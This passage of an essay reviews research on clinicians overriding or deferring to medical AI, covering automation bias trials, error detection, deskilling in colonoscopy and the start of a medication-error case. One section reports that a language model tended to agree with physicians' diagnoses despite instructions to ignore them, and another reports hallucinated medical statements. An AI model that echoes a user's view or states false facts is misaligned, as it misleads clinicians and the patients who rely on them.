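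Bjerring and Busch don't think following a superior AI system would be good for patients in every way. In their example, a system trained on millions of records gives a patient called Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Nobody can explain why, so when Mary asks what puts her at such high risk, her doctor can only mention how accurate the system is. In a second version, the system ranks the removal of both breasts far above hormonal treatment, though Mary would much prefer the hormonal treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each but can't explain the ranking. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who follows the superior system will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine, including shared decision-making, and they leave this conflict unresolved.

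In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that doctors can justifiably rely on such systems, and share decisions with patients, without explanations of this kind. Mary might learn more from how earlier patients fared on each treatment than from an account of the system's calculations. But those patients would have to be like her, which is hard to establish if nobody knows which of her characteristics matter.

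In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a case in which a doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm is about as confident that it is another. Some philosophers think you should become less confident when you learn that an equally competent person disagrees with you, while others think you may stick to your view. Grote and Berens find it reasonable for the doctor to defer to the algorithm, especially if the doctor is a novice, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

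Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens among the defenders of deference, but Grote and Berens are hesitant. They point out that many algorithms are overconfident, so the two 80% figures may not mean the same thing. They also worry that doctors will defer to protect themselves, since a doctor who ignores the algorithm and is wrong looks irresponsible.

In the embolism case, deference means giving the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats good average performance as if it made PE-TER an expert on this particular patient, and that it gives too little weight to Dr Parker's experience and the patient's fears. They add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors. This reason for caution is getting weaker, because AI now outperforms doctors on some complex reasoning tasks.

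However, the case is not really a counterexample to Bjerring and Busch. The obligation they describe applies only to a system that is better than the clinician, and PE-TER is only about as good. It also lacks what the clinician learns from meeting the patient. Bjerring and Busch mention an AI system for eye scans whose advantage over specialists shrank considerably once the specialists could see each patient's history and notes. The argument for deferring is strongest when the AI has all the information the clinician has.

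PE-TER's recommendation is also odd. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that the system compared this patient with other stable and generally healthy people, who did best on the full dose, but the patient has kidney disease and has bled before. If PE-TER left out these facts, Dr Parker has a reason to override it that anyone can check, much like Meehl's broken leg, but if it included them, she needs a different reason.

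### Letting the clinician overrule it

Most official guidance gives the clinician the last word. Pozzi and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the American Medical Association (AMA). The WHO wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions, and the AMA wants a human who can intervene in nearly all medical decisions. The 2018 Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, calls for a human to make the final decision whenever it affects someone's life or quality of life, if time and circumstances permit. The aim is usually to catch the software's errors and keep a person responsible.

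If Dr Parker overrules PE-TER, the patient gets no drug and close monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidance doesn't help her decide whether to do this. For example, FUTURE-AI, an international guideline from 2025, recommends that people overrule AI predictions "when necessary", but a doctor who dislikes algorithms may often think it necessary. Pozzi and colleagues also worry about treating the decision as all or nothing. PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and give a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

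The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it exaggerates the conflict between overruling the AI and deferring to it. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that no guideline tells doctors to reject the AI's advice whenever they disagree with it. The guidelines settle who has authority, and a doctor with the authority to overrule PE-TER can still follow its advice, compromise or phone a colleague.

Pozzi and colleagues have little evidence on how often overruling the AI harms patients. Their example comes from the Alton Towers theme park, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system in 2015 and five people were seriously injured. They say researchers have largely neglected the equivalent in medicine, where a clinician rejects a correct recommendation.

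### Asking a second clinician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. The doctor makes a diagnosis, and then the AI makes its own. The doctor can go ahead if the two agree, but must ask another physician for a second opinion if they conflict. Germany's breast cancer screening already requires a second expert to check the first one's reading. Under this rule, an AI could do that check, and a second human expert would be needed only when the readings differ.

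The rule comes from how doctors settle disagreements with each other. When two doctors of similar expertise read the same evidence differently, the one in charge can't simply dismiss the other's opinion. They can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI can't take part in this exchange because it doesn't respond to arguments. The doctor has to either accept a diagnosis they can't confirm or reject one they can't refute, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

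Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a reliable colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before the two doctors can discuss it. They think the surviving doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This is less obvious than they suggest, because if the colleague was right much more often than the survivor, many patients would want the survivor to adopt the diagnosis and take responsibility for doing so.

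The claim that software can't exchange reasons is becoming outdated. A doctor can now ask a language model why it flagged a possible embolism, raise an objection and get a revised answer. The model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer, and a model that changes its answer too easily is a poor check on the doctor's judgement. But the argument from responsibility applies even if software can exchange reasons, because an AI system, unlike a second physician, can't answer for a diagnosis.

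The rule only works if the doctor commits to a diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor who sees the AI's answer beforehand could fit their own diagnosis to it. One remedy they suggest is software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis must also be independent of the doctor's, because a language model that reads the doctor's notes first may simply repeat the doctor's view. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule loses some of the time AI could save. They would drop it in places with no doctors, where getting any diagnosis matters more.

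If the rule is extended to cover treatment, it requires Dr Parker to consult a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues give two reasons against this, neither very strong here. The first is that it could delay an urgent treatment, but the patient is stable and Dr Parker wants to wait and watch anyway, so there is probably time for a phone call. The second is that the colleague might give a third opinion, such as recommending a drug that dissolves clots. A colleague is unlikely to suggest this for so small a clot, since doctors reserve that treatment for exceptional cases.

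A more serious objection concerns cases where the doctor and the AI agree. Kempt and Nagel require nothing further in these cases, but Jongsma and Sand replied in 2022 that the doctor has just as great a duty to justify the diagnosis, because both could be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite later work that calls this "false confirmation". A doctor who rightly doubted a diagnosis may stop investigating once the AI agrees with it.

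### How often should a clinician override?

For a simple diagnosis, a calculation can compare the three answers. Suppose that 1,000 patients each need a yes-or-no diagnosis, and that the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
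| **Clinician right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The clinician and the AI disagree about 260 of the 1,000 patients (26%). The AI is right about 180 of these (69%), and the clinician is right about the other 80. If the clinician always defers to the AI, 900 patients get the correct diagnosis, compared with 800 if the clinician always overrules it.

Now suppose the clinician overrides the AI in a random third of their disagreements, about 87 cases. The clinician is right in about 27 and wrong in 60, so the number of correct diagnoses falls by 33, to 867. This 86.7% accuracy is higher than the clinician's own but lower than the AI's. A hospital that measured only whether the AI had helped its doctors would count this as a success, although more patients would have been diagnosed correctly if the doctors had never overridden the AI.

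Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error. If a clinician makes *n* overrides and is right in a share *q* of them, the number of correct diagnoses changes by

*qn* − (1 − *q*)*n* = (2*q* − 1)*n*

Overriding the AI increases the number of correct decisions only if the clinician is right in more than half of the overrides. A clinician who picks disagreements at random is right in 31% of them, so overriding helps only if the clinician can tell which disagreements are the ones where the AI is wrong. For example, a clinician who overrides 60 times and is right in 40 raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 920. Overrides can't raise it above 980, because in the remaining 20 cases the clinician and the AI agree on the wrong answer.

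Kempt and Nagel's rule does surprisingly well in this example. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, settles the 260 disputed cases. That doctor gets 208 right, which brings the total number of correct decisions to 928. The two doctors outvote the AI in 100 cases and are right in 64 of them, so overriding the AI is worthwhile when the second doctor agrees with the first.

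However, the result depends heavily on the second doctor's errors being independent. Disputed cases are often the hard ones, and two doctors with similar training may make the same mistake. If the second doctor is right in fewer than 69% of the disputed cases, the hospital would do better to follow the AI, which would also save the cost of 260 second opinions.

### Where the calculation stops applying

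An AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. Suppose the accuracy figures stay the same, but the clinician and the AI are both wrong about the same 60 patients instead of 20. They now disagree about only 180 patients, and the AI is right about 140 (78%) of them, so random overrides do even more damage than before. The clinician and the AI also agree on three times as many wrong diagnoses, and the rule of disagreement would catch none of them.

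The AI's accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* notes that individual clinicians' errors are largely idiosyncratic, whereas an AI model's errors can affect a whole subgroup in every hospital that uses it. Suppose the AI is right for only 60% of one group of 100 patients and 93% of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%, but when it disagrees with the clinician about someone in the smaller group, the clinician is right 73% of the time. The clinician should normally override the AI in these cases, provided someone has measured its accuracy in that group and told the clinician.

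Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent gut problem. Suppose that missing the heart condition is ten times as harmful as testing for it needlessly. If the AI diagnoses the gut problem and the doctor suspects the heart condition, the doctor should override the AI and order the tests if the chance of a heart condition is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the AI diagnoses the heart condition and the doctor suspects the gut problem, the doctor needs to be more than about 91% sure before skipping the tests. The doctor should therefore need much less confidence to override a reassuring result than an alarming one.

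The calculation isn't possible for the embolism, because there is no agreed correct answer to count. A sensible decision can still end badly, so a growing clot wouldn't prove that Dr Parker was wrong to monitor the patient, and a serious bleed wouldn't prove that PE-TER's recommendation was wrong. A hospital could compare how groups of similar patients fare under each treatment, but to rank the results it would still have to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

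### Sorting disagreements by kind

Pozzi and colleagues propose identifying the kind of disagreement before deciding how to respond. They distinguish disagreements about evidence, about how much weight the evidence deserves, and about values. They also list responses available to a doctor besides following or rejecting the AI, such as repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. They don't match these responses to the kinds of disagreement, but the table shows one way to do so.

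| Source of the disagreement | In the embolism case | What Dr Parker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PE-TER has the scan and perhaps the record. Dr Parker has also seen and talked to the patient | Check which facts PE-TER had; look for more evidence, such as clots in the legs |
| Weight | Both know about the earlier bleeding, but PE-TER counts it less heavily | Find out how severe and how recent the bleeding was; ask a colleague who treats bleeding disorders |
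| Values | PE-TER's advice guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed | Ask which risk the patient would rather take |

As the last row shows, it can be misleading to ask whether the doctor or the AI is more cautious, because their recommendations avoid different risks. A more accurate system or a second physician can help estimate how large the risks are, but neither can settle which one matters more to this patient. Dr Parker should also tell the patient about the embolism and the monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues think this duty is easy to miss if she simply declares PE-TER's output void.

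This proposal rests on an objection to treating either the doctor or the AI as an authority. Pozzi and colleagues use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives you a reason to disregard your other evidence. They think neither should usually have this status in a medical decision. An AI recommendation is one more piece of evidence, and disagreement can be useful because it reveals uncertainty the doctor might otherwise have overlooked.

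This describes the embolism case better than any of the three standard answers does, but it is less convincing for narrow diagnostic tasks. If an AI has proved more accurate than doctors at reading a certain kind of scan, and both have the same information, weighing its output properly as evidence will usually mean deferring to it. Pozzi and colleagues accept that each standard answer is sometimes right, and that a few tools, such as those that screen for diabetic eye disease, can provide a final result on their own.

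They also seem too fond of compromise. In their example, Dr Parker might combine the two recommendations by giving a short course of anticoagulants. This could be the best choice, but not merely because it falls between the two recommendations. Even a short course risks bleeding for no benefit if the clot is harmless, and it may not be enough if the clot is dangerous. Dr Parker needs a reason for the short course itself, just as she would for either of the other options.

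To classify a disagreement, a clinician needs to know something about what the AI did. Dr Parker can't tell whether she and PE-TER disagree about the evidence or about how to weigh it unless she knows whether PE-TER had the bleeding history. Pozzi and colleagues note that this gets harder as systems use more types of data, and that explanations of an AI's output can give doctors a false sense that the output is justified. But a list of the facts the system received would often be enough to rule out a disagreement about evidence, and developers can provide this list even when nobody can explain how the system calculated its output.

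Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. That is probably true, but it gives doctors little more help than a guideline that tells them to overrule the AI "when necessary". The systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* includes a suggestion to train physicians to manage these disagreements. Hospitals could also set a few defaults in the role specification. For a yes-or-no diagnosis in a group of patients where the AI has proved more accurate, the default could be to follow it unless the doctor can name a relevant fact it lacked or a difference in harm that justifies more caution. For a treatment that depends on the patient's priorities, someone should ask the patient about them before either the doctor's preference or the AI's recommendation becomes the default.

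Dr Parker has to decide tonight whether to give the patient an anticoagulant, even if she and the AI still disagree, but she can make the decision easy to revise. If the patient agrees to wait, Dr Parker could order an ultrasound of the legs, set a time for the next examination, and write down which findings would make her start the drug.

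## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Dr Parker can override a bad recommendation only if she notices that it is bad. Researchers have tested how often clinicians notice, mostly by giving them AI advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Clinicians miss many of these errors, and some popular remedies have done little to help. Most experiments use written cases, stored images or recordings, so they don't show how often clinicians catch errors while treating real patients.

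### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

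| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that in an earlier study of mammograms, by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004, experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

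Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They described the trial in a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the researchers put serious errors into three of the other group's six. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

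*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations had an accuracy of 90%, compared with 76% for those offered flawed ones. This 14-point gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, accuracy on the flawed cases was about 28 points lower, at 62%. If the errors also made no difference to the 30% of physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT, the drop among those who did was about 40 points.

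Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Both groups also had 20 hours of training, which did not remove automation bias but may have reduced it. Ashoo writes that training made no difference to the bias, but the trial can't support that claim because it had no untrained group for comparison.

A study in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, which Ashoo also summarises, measured error detection more directly. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters read medical information from GPT-4o that included hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). The clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. At this rate, four such clinicians would have to check every text independently to catch about half of the hallucinations,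 and more would be needed if they tended to miss the same ones.

Ashoo points out that experienced doctors might do better, but also explains why checking such text is hard for anyone. A doctor can quickly find out whether a cited study exists, but it takes much longer to read the study and see whether the model has overlooked, say, that the study excluded patients with kidney disease. Even if the model has described every study correctly, its conclusion may not follow from them or may not suit the patient. A doctor who checks all of this has done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

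Clinicians may also need to notice when a whole system has stopped working properly. In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

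The physicians seem to have trusted the AI too little at first and too much at the end. While the AI was 90% reliable, they were right 81% of the time and would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong. Physicians rejected about 58% of these answers, yet most of them didn't report that the system had deteriorated. Physicians can evidently reject individual answers without noticing a pattern in them, which supports Gaube and colleagues' proposal to have someone other than the doctor on duty watch for drift.

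The trial tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the task harder, so trust in the AI may not explain all of the fall in accuracy.

### When the advice is right

Doctors also reject good advice. Pranav Rajpurkar's team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, and an AI model outperformed 78% of them on a common measure of accuracy. But seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report of a talk by Rajpurkar, attributes this to automation neglect, meaning the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not. When the AI was unsure, its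 advice made the radiologists less accurate.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, found that AI influenced cardiologists even less. Working alone from heart ultrasounds, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. The AI identified every severe case using only the measurements, not the images. With its help, the cardiologists worked faster and agreed with each other more, but their reports changed little, especially those of the most experienced.

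So experience may protect doctors against bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept any advice, good or bad. A hospital that tells its doctors to be more sceptical of AI could lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. The override calculation in the previous section also shows that overriding at random does harm when the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

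### Why trials of language models disagree

Researchers often trace the current debate to a late 2023 trial with 50 American physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and graders who didn't know which group they were in scored their reasoning. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

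The result surprised many people because physicians with the model did worse than the model alone. But over half of the physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. They also had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully prepared the prompt used to test the model alone.

A later trial used the same cases and scoring, with better results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a clinician. The physician pasted in the whole case, and the physician and the AI each analysed it. The software then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after revising them. Physicians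 without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group using it.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh and colleagues' trial to the design of the collaboration, since the AI alone did about equally well in both. This is plausible, but the trials were a year apart, and fewer of the later trial's physicians were first-time users of generative AI (8%, against 32% in the earlier trial, by Everett and colleagues' count). The 75% also comes from one group's answers before they revised them, so some of that group's improvement may just reflect a second look at the case.

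Other trials since 2024 have also had more favourable results than Goh and colleagues'. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and others that suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use a workflow designed for collaboration.

These gains are compatible with Qazi and colleagues' results because the trials exposed doctors to different rates of AI error. Qazi and colleagues gave one group recommendations that were deliberately wrong half the time, while Everett and colleagues used whatever the AI produced, which was usually good. Suppose that doctors are right in 75% of cases alone, 90% when they see correct advice and 45% when they see wrong advice. They will be right in about 88% of cases if the AI is wrong in 5%, but in only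 67.5% if it is wrong in half. The AI helps them only if it is wrong in less than a third of cases. The same doctors would therefore perform much better in Everett and colleagues' trial than in Qazi and colleagues', even though they were equally prone to automation bias in both.

A high rate of planted errors therefore exaggerates the overall harm from automation bias. It may also make doctors more alert than they would be with a tool that is nearly always right. If so, the trials understate how often doctors would miss such a tool's rare errors.

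Average scores can improve without doctors catching the AI's errors. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases once the doctors had seen it, but fell in 12. Nearly all the doctors in the trial said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence.

### Forming a view first

Many people recommend that doctors commit to a view before they see the AI's answer, and Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement depends on their doing so. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think at a set point. One group in the heart-sound trial had to commit first, and it didn't improve their performance. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The trial had 48 physicians, so the gap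 may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that committing first protected them.

This may be because committing to an answer gives a physician no new information. A physician who can't tell one heart murmur from another has only a guess to compare with the AI's answer, and may well drop it when the two differ. Cognitive forcing should work better for a physician who knows the answer but would not otherwise stop to think of it.

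Everett and colleagues' trial also gives little support to having physicians assess a case before they see the AI's analysis. Overall, the two orders produced similar scores, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Because the AI in this trial was usually right, following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. The result therefore doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

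In the trial, physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the AI tended to agree with them. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the input contained them, despite instructions to disregard them, but in only 3% when it did not. Language models often lean towards agreeing with their users, perhaps because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement.

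If a model is given the doctor's answer before it produces its own, the doctor could easily mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. The obvious fix is for the software to withhold the doctor's answer until the model has answered, instead of including it and asking the model to ignore it.

Hospitals can also have clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, instead of having one hand the case to the other. A meta-analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians did better this way, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. It also found that a clinician and an AI together outperformed either one alone less often than expected.

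### Warnings and explanations

A more promising remedy is to tell doctors which recommendations to doubt. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two nudges. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating of how accurate the recommendation for that case was likely to be. Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

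The effect could therefore be large or barely noticeable, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two nudges. The traffic light was also more than a nudge. Its rating was an average from three language models of different families, which is close to a second opinion from three more AIs. This extra information may explain why the traffic light worked where simply asking doctors to think first did not. However, it will fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the doctor more likely to accept the error. If the other models can reliably spot an error, the software could also withhold or correct the recommendation before any doctor sees it.

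Explanations are a less dependable way to help clinicians catch AI errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation. The students were beginners and had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

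The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these helped clinicians understand the AI or diagnose more accurately. But in 22, including some of the 38, the form of the explanation mattered, and some forms increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much.

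### From written cases to live care

Reviews of this research can give a more favourable picture than the experiments on wrong advice. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of the 140 studies (86%) reported positive results for human-AI collaboration. They warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well collaboration works, because a "positive result" could be a more accurate diagnosis, a faster report or a doctor who liked the software.

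Many of the studies also couldn't show whether clinicians improved on the AI's answers. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. Without that result, it's impossible to tell whether clinicians made the AI's answers worse by overriding them, as in the earlier calculation.

Few of the studies followed patients. Of 26 studies of treatment decisions, for example, four measured outcomes such as asthma attacks or deaths. Strong and colleagues conclude that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but seldom test them, which leaves a gap between the expectations policies set for human oversight and what studies have measured.

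Doctors in a clinic might catch more AI errors than doctors in an experiment. They can examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. But they might also catch fewer, because they have other patients waiting and don't think they are being tested. Everett and colleagues add that written cases may favour the AI, because language models are often trained on texts that include such cases. Written cases also don't test how well doctors gather the facts, which is a large part of their work.

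*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care that looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. It compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A program used to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

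This is reassuring about copying but provides little evidence about whether doctors catch errors. If the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the doctors, their notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had thought for themselves. To find out whether doctors catch errors, researchers would need to know which of the chatbot's statements were wrong and what the doctors did about them.

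It is hard to measure how well clinicians catch AI errors in live care, because nobody can ethically let a planted error reach a patient, and the right answer to a real case often emerges late or never. Neely suggests that organisations plant known errors in the work people review and measure how many they catch. A hospital could do this by mixing old cases into a radiologist's list, provided it removed the results before anyone acted on them.

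### Loss of skill

Catching an AI's errors takes skill, and clinicians may lose that skill if they use AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of the procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).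 The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when the AI was on, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). This was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-off days in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before anyone used AI, so whether the AI seems to improve detection depends on the comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison group had got used to having it.

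However, the before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

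Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients in the two periods also differed, perhaps in ways that the adjustment missed. And it isn't clear how much the decline matters for cancer, since doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods.

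Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation of the study in a letter. They distinguish automation bias, a lapse of judgement in a particular case, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. For example, an endoscopist might search each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider skill reallocation harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to these and other critics that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials should now test whether the effect is real.

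A Norwegian trial has since done part of this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in ordinary care, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

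| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill, though some individual doctors improved and others got worse.

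Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. This is more reassuring for doctors who stop using AI than for hospitals that keep it, because if a hospital's system fails, the doctors on duty will have used it recently, as the Polish doctors had.

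The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could hide a loss.

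There is little evidence outside colonoscopy on whether using AI erodes clinicians' skills. Strong and colleagues found that the studies in their review rarely mentioned loss of skill and never tracked it systematically over time. The problem could be more serious for trainees, who may never acquire skills that older doctors only risk losing.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. Alternating days with and without AI, as the Polish centres did, would allow both. But if the AI finds growths that doctors miss, some patients' growths may go undetected on days without it, so doctors should do some of the practice in simulations.

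## Decision support that failed where human roles were unclear

In most of those experiments, one doctor was responsible for judging the AI's answer. In a hospital, several people may handle the same output, and each may assume that somebody else has checked it. The case for role specifications rests on the premise that unclear roles cause harm. If they do, some of that harm should be visible in real deployments that went wrong.

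A failure supports this view only if a clearer role would have changed the result with the same software, staff and equipment. Some of the software below is much simpler than AI, but its users also had to decide whether to act on what it showed them.

### An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

Pablo Garcia was 16 when he entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy in July 2013. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He regularly took the antibiotic Septra. That evening he swallowed 38½ tablets instead of one. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

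The software was an electronic ordering system with no AI in it. Garcia's usual dose was one 160 mg tablet. Because he weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital dosed children under 40 kg by weight, the doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram and the system worked out a dose of 193 mg. No tablet came in that size, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead. She typed in 160 without noticing that the unit was still milligrams per kilogram:

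160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

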